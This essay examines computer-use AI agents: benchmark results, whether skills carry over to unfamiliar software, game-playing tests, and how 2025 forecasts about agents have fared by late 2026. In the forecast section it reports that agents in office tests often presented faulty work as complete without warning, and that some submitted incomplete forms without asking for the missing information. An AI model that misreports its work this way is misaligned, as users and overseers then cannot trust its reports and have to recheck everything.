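The closest comparison for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, comes from a different test, Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional work with many steps. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points while costing under a third as much to run. GPT-6 Astra had scored 59.3%, so the new score is about 64.5%. It led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, although Fable's result excludes nine tasks in which a substitute model was used. Graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks,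 so these results are better evidence about long tasks in general than about using graphical software.

### How far behind software?

In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* The best models had horizons of an hour or more on many tests of reasoning and programming, but only about two minutes on OSWorld and on WebArena, which tests tasks on websites. METR suggested that poor tools might partly explain the short horizons. The median OSWorld task takes two minutes, so the test could not have revealed a horizon of several hours.

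Software horizons have grown enormously since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had to add longer tasks to keep measuring, because those behind the original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which over a year comes to

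$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$$

The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* had found the same tenfold yearly growth in time horizons in early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizeable share of compute spending. By November 2026 that had not happened.

Any estimate of the computer-use horizon in late 2026 is rough. Fable 5.1 completed 42% of tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours, and success falls with length, so its 50% horizon is probably between half an hour and an hour and a half. That would make software horizons roughly 20 to 50 times as long, compared with at least 30 times in 2025. On these figures, computer use has improved about as fast as software work without clearly catching up. The computer-use horizon is now close to the best model's software horizon in March 2025, which was about an hour, so computer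 use trails by about a year and a half.

The comparison is crude because the two sets of tasks differ in more than length. XLANG Lab deliberately included things that agents find hard, such as moving pop-ups and conflicting records. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes from its results that the trends in software carry over only partly to other computer work. The time people took to complete a task was a better predictor of how many steps an agent would take than of whether it would succeed.

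Still, the software results bear on coherence over very long tasks, one of three things Besiroglu suggests AI might lack. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, meaning they rewrote it in a language a computer can check. This took far more steps than an expense claim, so the models must be able to stay coherent over at least some long tasks.

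Formal proofs and programs give an agent unusual help because the checker rejects a faulty line at once and usually indicates where the fault is. This pushes $r$ in the repair formula close to 1 for a large class of mistakes. But an old reimbursement website accepts the wrong amount without showing an error, so the agent has to check its own work, and the failures above suggest that current agents do this badly.

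Recent progress has followed the same division. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up most clearly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and warned that progress in other work may not have sped up as much. METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing new tests of AI. METR's researchers considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

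Long office work falls between these extremes. Programs can check most of the final state of an expense claim, so XLANG Lab could score it and developers can train on tasks like it. But while the agent is working, it gets no signal that a receipt is missing or that it should stop and ask.

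## Does the skill carry over to software the model was not trained on?

Developers know that agents will have to file expense claims, so they can build practice tasks around Excel, Gmail and a typical reimbursement site. They can do the same for most of the programs in the tests so far. At work, though, an agent will also have to use software that nobody has copied for it to practise on, such as a hospital's booking system, a supplier's ordering portal or a program that came out last week.

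### The rehearsal argument

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, saw the amount of practice as a bad sign in itself. A supply chain of companies was building environments to teach models to navigate a browser or do financial modelling in Excel, but people don't have to rehearse every program they might need. Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, the rehearsal is pointless, and if they won't, AI that can do most office jobs is not close. Patel took the laboratories' spending as a sign that they didn't expect models to learn this way soon.

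Teaching a model Excel once, during training, is more efficient than teaching it again in every company. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought that most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. At a dinner, a biologist had described examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. Patel thought this missed what makes human workers valuable, which is that nobody has to build them a new training pipeline for each small task, such as reading slides prepared in one laboratory's particular way.

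Douglas had made the opposite case seven months earlier, when he compared RL to the step from GPT-2, which needed separate training for each job, to GPT-4, which did not. On this view, a model gains a general skill by practicing on Excel and a few hundred other programs. Both Patel and Douglas would therefore expect laboratories to buy a lot of practice environments, so we can't tell from the purchases which of them is right.

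Trenton Bricken, in the same conversation with Patel, also doubted that people need so little rehearsal. Someone opening Photoshop for the first time would probably go online to watch another person use it. Patel answered that models surely get at least that much material for every task. Bricken thought models might still be too small, since larger ones learn from fewer examples. Research at Anthropic had found that small models use separate neurons for different languages, while larger ones share more neurons across languages. If software works the same way, a large model might have one general concept of submitting a form, where a small one learns it separately for each website. But Bricken conceded that behaviours learned through RL, such as backtracking, were not yet generalising "incredibly well".

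If Patel is right, practice should raise scores on the practised programs but have little effect on programs that no developer has copied, and an agent that has used an unfamiliar program for a month should be hardly better at it than on the first day. If Douglas is right, the gap between practised and unpractised programs should shrink as RL covers more programs.

### Training on some programs and testing on others

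Most evaluations of RL for agents train and test in the same environment, as *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* points out, so they can't show whether a skill carries over. In *ComputerSD*, however, Du, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 8 billion parameters on OSWorld's short desktop tasks, leaving out all tasks in the Chrome browser and all those that need more than one program. They then tested the models on all of OSWorld and on a separate set of Windows tasks.

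| Model and training | Practised programs (222 tasks) | Held-out tasks (139) | Windows tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, before | 40.5% | 23.0% | 19.2% |
| – after ordinary RL | 48.2% | 21.6% | 23.3% |
| – after RL with feedback on each step | 47.5% | 27.5% | 24.5% |
| EvoCUA-8B, before | 47.3% | 31.6% | 24.4% |
| – after ordinary RL | 52.2% | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| – after RL with feedback on each step | 55.7% | 35.4% | 27.8% |

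After ordinary RL, with a single reward at the end of each attempt, one model solved about 17 more tasks on the practised programs and the other 11 more. Both models lost 1.4 points on the held-out tasks, but that is only two tasks, so the training probably made no difference there. These results seem to fit Patel's prediction, but the difference between practised and held-out tasks is probably exaggerated. For the practised programs, Du and colleagues seem to have tested the models on the same tasks they trained on, so some of the gain could be familiarity with those tasks.

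Du and colleagues' own method adds feedback after every action. A second model compares the screens before and after the action, scores the step and writes some advice. Suppose the agent looked for the page margins in the Edit menu, and the advice is to try Format. The training program then calculates how much the advice would have changed the probability of what the agent did:

$$\delta = \log \pi(y \mid h, g) - \log \pi(y \mid h)$$

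Here $y$ is a token the agent wrote, $h$ is everything it had seen up to then, and $g$ is the advice. A click on Edit is less probable with the advice than without it, so $\delta$ is negative and training makes that click rarer. Advice can also shift the probability of harmless tokens, so the method gives more weight to shifts that agree with the step's score. The agent gets no advice during the test.

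With this feedback, the two models gained 4.5 and 3.8 points on the held-out tasks, or about six and five tasks. Relating an action to its visible effect is useful in any program, which may be why the improvement carried over. However, the model that writes the advice had learned from examples by Kimi K3, a much stronger model, so some of the gain may come from Kimi K3's knowledge.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, saw a similar pattern in four text-only environments: an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They trained a small model in one environment at a time and tested it in the other three. As scores rose in the training environment, they fell in the unseen ones.

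How much they fell depended on the training environment, and realism was not the main factor. Training on Sokoban carried over to the science laboratory better than training on household tasks did, even though the household and laboratory tasks are much alike. Other skills held up best when the environment gave the model a lot of information to sift through and required long plans. Adding irrelevant details to what the model saw also helped, as did having it reason before acting. If this also holds for computer use, a developer who wants general skill may get more from cheap, cluttered environments than from a faithful $300,000 copy of Slack.

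A larger model with more varied practice gave a more encouraging result. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* found that ByteDance's agent improved from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks, after RL that was mostly in web browsers. That is almost twice its gain on desktop tasks. Phones weren't entirely new to the model, so the result shows that practice in one environment can strengthen a skill in another, but not that it can create one. The result fits Douglas's expectation that breadth and scale bring generalisation, but it is a single comparison, and the model and tests differed from those in the experiments where gains from ordinary RL failed to carry over.

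### The same task in a different app

In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only the app. They took the 11 phone apps that AndroidWorld uses in ten categories, such as clocks, calendars and contacts, and added 41 others that do the same jobs. One task is to set an alarm for 6 p.m., and a program checks whether that alarm exists and is switched on, whichever clock app the agent used. The researchers kept a task for an app only if a person could complete it there with the taps and swipes available to the agent.

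Eleven agents working from the instruction alone completed 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. So they kept about 70% of their success rate, which is a serious loss but far from having to learn each app afresh. The results for particular agents suggest two different causes. Half of the tasks came from AndroidWorld and half were new:

| Agent | AndroidWorld's tasks, original apps | AndroidWorld's tasks, new apps | New tasks, original apps | New tasks, new apps |
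|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | 79.0% | 58.9% |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 28.6% | 23.2% | 19.1% |
| Average of all 13 agents tested | 46.0% | 32.7% | 45.2% | 31.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well on new tasks as on old ones when the app stayed the same, but lost 20 to 29 points when the app changed. UI Voyager, a small model trained to operate phones, lost 31 points on new tasks even in the same app. The new tasks were no harder for the average agent, so UI Voyager had probably learned to do AndroidWorld's own tasks without getting much better at using the apps.

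Tran and colleagues also gave five of the agents a list of steps that would apply in any app. This raised success by 3.2 points in half of the categories and lowered it by 3.5 in the others. The agents still had to find the right controls on an unfamiliar screen.

Unfamiliarity may account for only part of the loss, because the new apps could also be harder to use. Nobody outside the companies knows which apps most of these agents were trained on. None of the agents was among the best of late 2026, and the newest models may navigate an unfamiliar screen more easily. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate controls in professional software, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

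### Stuck in Mount Moon

Besiroglu proposed a stricter test in April 2025, when Patel asked what would persuade him that no further breakthrough was needed. The model would have to download and finish a game released after its training ended, with no tutorials and no earlier versions that people could have discussed online. Finishing such a game takes many hours, so it would test vision, planning and persistence as well as learning unfamiliar controls.

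Patel had already brought up *Claude Plays Pokémon*, a livestream in which Anthropic's models play Pokémon Red, a 1990s children's game. Erdil thought the case supported his view. Claude could probably have given decent advice to a player lost in Mount Moon, a cave early in the game, but it got stuck there for 48 hours. Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent nearly 80 hours in the cave on one visit. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes another attempt, in which Claude got out by deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint, which sent it back to a nearby Pokémon Center. It then deleted its notes on the cave because it wrongly believed it had got through.

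Later models had little trouble with Mount Moon but got stuck further on, according to *a year late claude finally beats pokemon*, an account on the forum LessWrong by people who followed the stream. Claude Opus 4.5 got through the cave in about 1,000 steps of reasoning, then spent over 50,000 in an office tower because it ignored a key card lying on the floor. A mansion with switches and barriers took it another 112,000. Opus 4.6 needed only about 30,000 steps to reach Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles, but months later it was still there, in a cave that required pushing boulders onto switches.

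One viewer noticed that Opus 4.6 could often detect that the switch looked different from the rest of the floor, but treated it as decoration. People had first blamed the model's vision. At one point the model wrote down what a switch looked like. This helped with later puzzles until the model deleted the note while cleaning up its memory.

Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. By then its scaffold let it zoom in on the screen, save pictures and enter longer sequences of button presses. Its developer had also removed some help, such as a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's decisions. Nobody seems to have run the older models with the new scaffold, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from the model. Still, Opus 4.7 recognised the switches without zooming, and it was quicker to try something else when a plan failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished the almost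 identical Pokémon Blue a year earlier, but with much more help from its scaffold. A Gemini model later finished it with about as little help as Claude had.

Models did eventually learn to act on information from their training, as Patel had expected, through small improvements over more than a year. This progress doesn't satisfy Besiroglu's test, because the walkthroughs were in the models' training data. The first Gemini run got further than an early Claude because it recalled that the way out of one city was past a small tree on the east side. The walkthroughs seem to have helped less with individual puzzles, which the models had to solve on their own.

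### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 removes the walkthroughs. It is a set of small, turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. The non-profit behind the test keeps some of the games semi-private to stop developers from training on them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following results on those games:

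| Reasoning effort | Neutral scaffold | OpenAI's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both scaffolds supply everything needed to solve the games, but they differ in what they keep from one request to the next. The neutral scaffold keeps only the notes the model writes. OpenAI's scaffold also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

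GPT-6 Astra played with both scaffolds, so the 37-point gap between its best scores reflects memory, and the model must have been able to work out the rules of nearly all the games. Even with no reasoning, it scored 96.7% with OpenAI's scaffold, 34 points above its best result with the neutral one. Human players also remember their earlier moves, so OpenAI's conditions are arguably the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize nonetheless thinks a truly general AI should manage with the neutral scaffold.

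However, the 99.9% can't be used to rank models. News reports often compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the neutral scaffold. On that scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for Sol, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Sol and Opus 5 might also do much better with scaffolds that suited them, but GPT-6 Astra's lead under equal conditions is very large.

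The model also learned quickly. With OpenAI's scaffold and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median successful player among the about 500 members of the public ARC Prize had tested. In one game, it noted that pressing the point (49, 18) rotated a part of the mechanism and that pressing (59, 11) lengthened another. A person using a new program spends much of their time working out what unlabelled controls do, and Patel's argument gave little reason to expect a model to do this so well without rehearsal.

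It is less certain how much of this applies to office software. The games respond the same way every time, and each has a definite goal. A booking system may have hundreds of controls, a page that fails to load and a cancellation rule that isn't shown on the screen. ARC Prize itself says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. Some of the games are public, so developers could also have practised on the general format. OpenAI says its scaffold settings don't specifically target the test, but it hasn't said what kind of training produced the jump from Sol. If the training was broader RL, the result is what Douglas predicted.

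ARC-AGI-3 therefore meets Besiroglu's condition that there be no guides, but its games are far smaller than the commercial games he had in mind. Pokémon Red is long enough but much too well known. Finishing a long, newly released commercial game, with a scaffold not written for that game, would be much stronger evidence than either.

### Notes or retraining?

In ARC-AGI-3 the model learned each game during a single attempt, without any change to its parameters. Patel complained that a model can become quite useful in the middle of a session, once it has learned what a person wants, but forgets all of this when the session ends. He told Douglas that people don't get better at their jobs by having somebody update their written instructions. Douglas thought it was an open question whether a capable model with good written notes would be enough, or whether developers would have to update its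 parameters for each user.

Notes work after one experience, a person can read and correct them, and they don't disturb the model's other skills. A company could write down that purchases above €500 need a second approval, and an agent would follow the rule the next morning. Manuals can serve the same purpose. *TutorialGUI* (2026) builds a library of skills for scientific programs from their official tutorials and from practice in the programs, without changing the model. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) describes a single agent, built on Google's Gemini models, that operated four programs with written instructions for each. The researchers wrote the programs for the study, so they can't have been in the model's training data, though an agent that can operate a program may still do the job badly.

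Notes can fail, as they did when Claude played Pokémon and deleted correct notes and wrote down false ones. An agent also won't record something if it doesn't realise it matters. Some skills are hard to put into words, too. The biologist probably couldn't write a description of macrophages that covered every doubtful dot. Saved pictures may help. Opus 4.7 used an old screenshot to recognise a Pokémon Center that it had mistaken for a shop. But nobody knows how many examples a model would have to keep in context to match a person who has looked at slides for years.

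Updating the parameters could store that kind of skill, but training needs a reward, and everyday work rarely provides a clear one. Douglas gave the example of a programmer who sees that Claude's code is 90% right, closes the window and copies out the useful part. Treating that as a failure would teach the model the wrong lesson. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds that judging a whole attempt may require reviewing hundreds of screenshots.

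Work also supplies too few attempts. Du and colleagues used 180 rounds of 32 attempts, or 5,760 in all, to gain a few percentage points. An agent that files 50 expense claims a month for one company would need

$$\frac{5{,}760}{50 \times 12} = 9.6 \text{ years}$$

to make that many. It would also get only one try at each claim, with no other attempts to compare it with.

Some researchers combine the two approaches. *UI-Mem* (2026) stores an agent's experience as written memory and uses it to guide some of the attempts during RL. In its experiments, this guidance produced successes where ordinary RL often had none, and the agent gradually learned what the memory contained. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) changes both the notes and the model after an agent encounters an unfamiliar phone app. These methods could let retraining work with far fewer attempts, but they still need a way to tell good attempts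 from bad ones.

Patel expected learning on the job to arrive gradually and to reach human level five to ten years from December 2025. Patel also thought that copies of a model might eventually pool what they learned. A thousand agents, each filing 50 claims a month for a different company, would together make 5,760 attempts in about three and a half days. From these they could learn how reimbursement sites usually work, but they would still have to learn each company's approval rules and habits from that company's own 50 claims a month, or from notes.

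## Have the predictions of each side come true?

Most of the dated forecasts about computer use come from the spring of 2025. Erdil made his to Patel in April, Douglas made several to Patel in May, and Patel added more in the June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described in April how AI might take over its own development within about two years, and attached OSWorld scores to some of the dates. On 5 December 2026 the forecasts stood like this:

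| Forecaster | Claim | Due | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, April 2025 | Agents will probably be able to book a flight | End of 2025 | Probably right | OpenAI showed an agent booking a trip in July 2025 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | 65% on OSWorld | August 2025 | One or two months late | 45.2% in mid-2025, over 65% by early October |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | 80% on OSWorld by a public model | April 2026 | On time or slightly late | 75.0% in March; a model in use by June scored 83.5% |
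| Douglas, May 2025 | Flight booking "totally solved" | May 2026 | Undecided | High scores on web tasks, but not near 100% |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Three effects in a row in Photoshop, some needing a selection | May 2026 | Undecided | Indirect, from other image editing |
| Douglas, May 2025 | No tax filing "with a high degree of trust" | May 2026 | Probably right | The best agent completed a fifth of long office tasks in June |
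| Douglas, May 2025 | Reliable company expense reports | End of 2026 | Not due, doubtful | The best agent completes 42% of long office tasks |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Agents point out what they are unsure of | End of 2026 | Not due, doubtful | Most faulty office work came without a warning |
| Patel, June 2025 | Bet against reliable computer use | End of 2026 | Not due, probably right for long tasks | The same 42% |
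| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that AI does a small business's taxes end to end | 2028 | Not due | Agents manage tasks of about an hour half the time |
| Erdil, April 2025 | AI can do everything a remote worker does | Around 2045 | Not due | – |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI can beat any game on Steam, the online games shop | 2027 | Not due | – |

### Booking a flight

OpenAI's July 2025 announcement of ChatGPT agent had an animation at the top of the page showing the agent booking a trip on Expedia. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, grades its own predictions, cites the animation as a sign that such agents had arrived.

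One success in an advertisement is weak evidence, and there had been earlier successes. Bricken told Patel that an early internal demo of computer use he tried at Anthropic had planned a camping trip, navigated a US government booking site and checked the weather. He still thought agents were not reliable enough, because the web is full of cookie notices and other interruptions.

Erdil forecast only that agents would be able to book a flight, so he was probably right. Douglas agreed to a stronger claim, that the problem would be "totally solved" by May 2026. ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 completed 88% of the web tasks in Online-Mind2Web in 2025, which means it failed about one in eight. Newer models presumably do better, but people buying tickets would want far fewer failures than that. An independent count of completed bookings would settle the question.

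Although Erdil was the sceptic, his deadline for AI to book flights was five months earlier than Douglas's, so we would not learn much from flight booking about which of them understood computer use better.

### The OSWorld scores

Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined that agents in mid-2025 could take an instruction such as "open my budget spreadsheet and sum this month's expenses", which is nearly the same as the cell C5 task. They forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, up from Operator's 38%. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) found that the best score in mid-2025 was 45.2%, a gain of about 7 points instead of the expected 27.

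AI systems closed most of the gap to the forecast within weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61.4% at the end of September, and *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that a GPT-5 agent built by Simular then passed the forecast figure. That agent attempted each task ten times and chose among the results, which is expensive, so how late the forecast came true depends on whether ten attempts should count as one.

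It is harder to tell when models reached the forecast 80%. OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, which XLANG Lab included in its June tests of long tasks, scored 83.5%. Opus 4.7 was public by May and scored 82.8% with an improved scaffold, so a model capable of 80% may have been available close to the deadline.

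XLANG Lab repaired the test after Kokotajlo and colleagues made these forecasts, and Epoch AI warns that such corrections can look like progress by the models. The repair probably doesn't make the forecast look more accurate than it was, since Claude Sonnet 4 scored about the same before and after it.

Computer use seems to have kept closer to the scenario's schedule than AI progress in general has. The AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace it had predicted. OSWorld scores took about six months to reach a level they were forecast to reach in four or five, which is roughly 70–80% of the predicted pace.

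Most other forecasters had expected less. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median of about 350 forecasts for the OSWorld score at the end of 2025 was 60%, and the actual score was 72.6%. Some of those who guessed low thought OSWorld needed skill with images, which language models often lack. Those who guessed high thought the remaining obstacles were engineering problems that more time and effort would solve, which is close to Douglas's view.

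But the survey also shows why these scores can't settle the dispute. People who expected AI to outdo humans at every task by 2030 forecast the year's technical benchmarks no better than people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that people who doubt that the scores measure the right thing can expect them to rise fast and still expect full automation to take decades. It gives Erdil as an example.

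### Photoshop, expenses and taxes

Patel asked Douglas whether, by May 2026, an agent would be able to go into Photoshop and add three effects in sequence, some of which required selecting part of a photo. "Totally," Douglas said. By then, the leading models were passing at least three-quarters of the tasks in OSWorld, which include some image editing. On the longer test, though, GPT-5.5 wrote a script instead of using the image editor, which would not meet Patel's condition. Only a trial in Photoshop could show whether Douglas was right.

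The two sides were closer on taxes than Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay suggests. According to the essay, Douglas and Bricken forecast that by the end of 2026 you could tell an agent "Go do my taxes" and it would collect invoices, decide which purchases were business expenses, ask about the doubtful ones and file the return. Douglas had been more cautious in the interview. He expected that an agent in May 2026 could click through TurboTax, a tax program, but might miss something. When Patel moved the date to the end of 2026, Douglas still said the whole job depended on whether somebody at a laboratory cared enough to train for it. He gave an unconditional "Absolutely" only for receipts and company expense reports.

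His caution about May has held up. A month later, the best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. When XLANG Lab compared agents by task length, none completed a task that takes a person longer than 163 minutes. A tax return with a year of receipts could easily take that long.

People also make mistakes on their taxes. Douglas asked Patel what share of America's returns Patel would get wrong, and Bricken admitted to having overpaid as a student. Patel answered that a person would get the typical return right and wouldn't fail in the ways a model does. Bricken added that few people might use even a capable agent, because taxes come once a year and giving software access to every account may be more trouble than doing them by hand. So if hardly anyone used an agent in the 2026 tax season, that would be weak evidence of what agents could do.

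The expense forecast has 26 days left. Judging by the 98% scores on short office tasks, the best agents already seem good enough for a routine claim with a few clear receipts and an ordinary form. They probably aren't good enough for a claim like the one in *OSWorld 2.0*, where the rules change halfway through and the documents conflict. Claude Fable 5.1 gets everything right in 41.7% of that test's tasks. XLANG Lab made the tasks hard on purpose, so the average company claim is surely easier, but software that submits requests for money must meet a high standard to count as reliable.

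Douglas also expected agents to point out what they were unsure of by the end of 2026, though he said doing this consistently would be "somewhat tricky". This forecast looks less likely to come true. In Artificial Analysis's office tests, agents usually reported faulty work as done without a warning, though weaker models probably produced most of the faulty work. In XLANG Lab's visa task, some agents submitted an incomplete form without asking for the missing information.

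An agent's ability to flag doubtful work may matter more than its completion rate. An agent that finished 42% of claims correctly and marked the others as doubtful would save an accounts department a lot of work. If it marked none as doubtful, someone would have to check every claim.

### Reports from everyday use

Unusually for optimists about AI, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that the agents of mid-2025 would struggle to get widespread use. The AI Futures Project judged in February 2026 that the agents had struggled.

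By September some users were much happier with computer use. Furze (2026), a consultant and author, writes in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that computer use has "for the most part" been solved. Furze regularly has Claude work through the Chrome browser to manage parts of a website, update course materials and do business administration. This is real work on sites that weren't built as tests. But the account comes from one enthusiastic and skilled user and includes no count of failures. A person who knows the website well can also spot mistakes quickly.

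Furze describes the products of August and September 2026, built on Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, as the first fully functional ones on sale. By that account, good computer use arrived three or four months after Douglas's deadline of May. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern in forecasts by the heads of AI companies. Advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months, while superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, expected slower progress than actually occurred.

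Computer-use assistants have become available faster than people have started using them. In February 2025 Furze predicted that every major browser and operating system would have one within a year. Microsoft did add one to its Edge browser, but Furze had yet to meet anyone who knew about it. OpenAI released Atlas, a browser for its agent, then retired it and moved the features into its desktop app.

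Patel (2026), who uses AI every day, was less satisfied in late November. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel writes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". The complaint is mainly that AI doesn't learn a channel's taste and habits over months, so even an agent that never misclicked might not satisfy Patel.

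### Patel's even odds for 2028

Patel's forecast about taxes was more demanding than anything Douglas promised. The AI would have to do in full what a competent general manager could do in a week, including chasing people for missing invoices. Patel compared computer use in 2025 to GPT-2 and the ability to do the tax job to GPT-4, and noted that language models had taken four years to get from one to the other.

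We can check roughly whether agents are on course. Computer-use agents now have a 50% time horizon of about an hour, and a working week is 40 hours. Half the returns coming out right would hardly count as competent, so suppose the standard is 80%. By Ord's rule, an agent is 80% reliable on tasks about 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon. The number of doublings still needed is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{40}{0.32 \times 1}\right) \approx 7$$

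At METR's latest rate for software, one doubling every 3.6 months, seven doublings take about 25 months, until around the end of 2028. At the rate Patel quoted in April 2025, one doubling every seven months, they take about four years, until around the end of 2030. Even odds for 2028 therefore still look reasonable. The starting figure could be wrong by a factor of two, which would move the result by one doubling, and the calculation assumes that computer use keeps improving as fast as software work.

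Replying to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, said that he and Dwarkesh Patel hardly disagreed. Kokotajlo expected AI to match the best programmers around early 2028, which he thought was roughly equivalent to being able to do the taxes. Their serious disagreement was over when AI would learn on the job as people do. Patel gave even odds of this by 2032, and Kokotajlo by the end of 2028.

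### How the forecasters have moved

On 13 November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away.

Patel opens with reasons from mathematics and AI research, not from operating ordinary software through a screen. In two years, models had gone from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research is like the kind of mathematics models do best, because an experiment can show whether a new training method works without anyone understanding why. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

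Patel still holds the earlier doubts. Eleven days later, Patel said that AI remained worse than people at almost everything and that people master a new video game far faster. Patel now expects automated AI researchers to find whatever is missing. If they do, an agent might file a small business's taxes by 2028 using a method that nobody has invented yet. Patel would then have been right about the date, but the methods that gave language models reasoning might still not have been enough.

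Patel was one of many people who revised their forecasts that month. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links these revisions to a report by METR and includes a new revision by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts had lengthened during 2025. By late November, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

Erdil changed his forecast less. In April 2025 he told Patel that around 2045 AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker does. In the debate with Kokotajlo that Patel published on 27 November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040. If "full" includes physical work, which the earlier forecast left out, the change is larger than five years suggests. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.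 Erdil attributed the difference to a disagreement about how far AI could speed up its own improvement with a fixed supply of chips and data, and did not cite computer use.

One of Erdil's forecasts for 2027 bears directly on computer use. In the 2025 interview, he said that AI still seemed very far from being able to download an ordinary new game from Steam and play it. He now expects AI to beat any game on Steam within a year. His view on this has changed much more than his date for full automation.

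### Forecasts that separate the two sides

Nearly all the forecasts whose dates have passed are about short tasks, which both sides expected agents to master soon. Success at these tasks is some evidence against the view that computer use would not work for years, but neither Erdil nor Patel held that view.

The expense forecast distinguishes Douglas's view from Patel's better, because Douglas was certain of it and Patel was betting against reliable agents by the same date. People could still disagree about what counts as reliable and how complicated an expense claim has to be. A fair test would use a few hundred real claims from companies whose systems the agent had never practised on, count only entirely correct claims as successes, and record whether the agent had warned of problems with the rest.

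OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. The median forecaster in Epoch AI's survey had expected $16 billion. But Besiroglu had told Patel that even $100 billion for OpenAI alone would not change his mind much, while $500 billion would. The revenue totals also don't separate computer use from chatbots and programming, so they don't measure how well agents use computers.

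The Steam forecast is the best test with a set date because it is close to the test Besiroglu proposed in 2025 for whether another breakthrough is needed. Douglas's view also implies that broader RL will produce this sort of skill. Erdil now expects it in 2027 but still puts full automation around 2040, so he evidently thinks much work will remain after that skill arrives.
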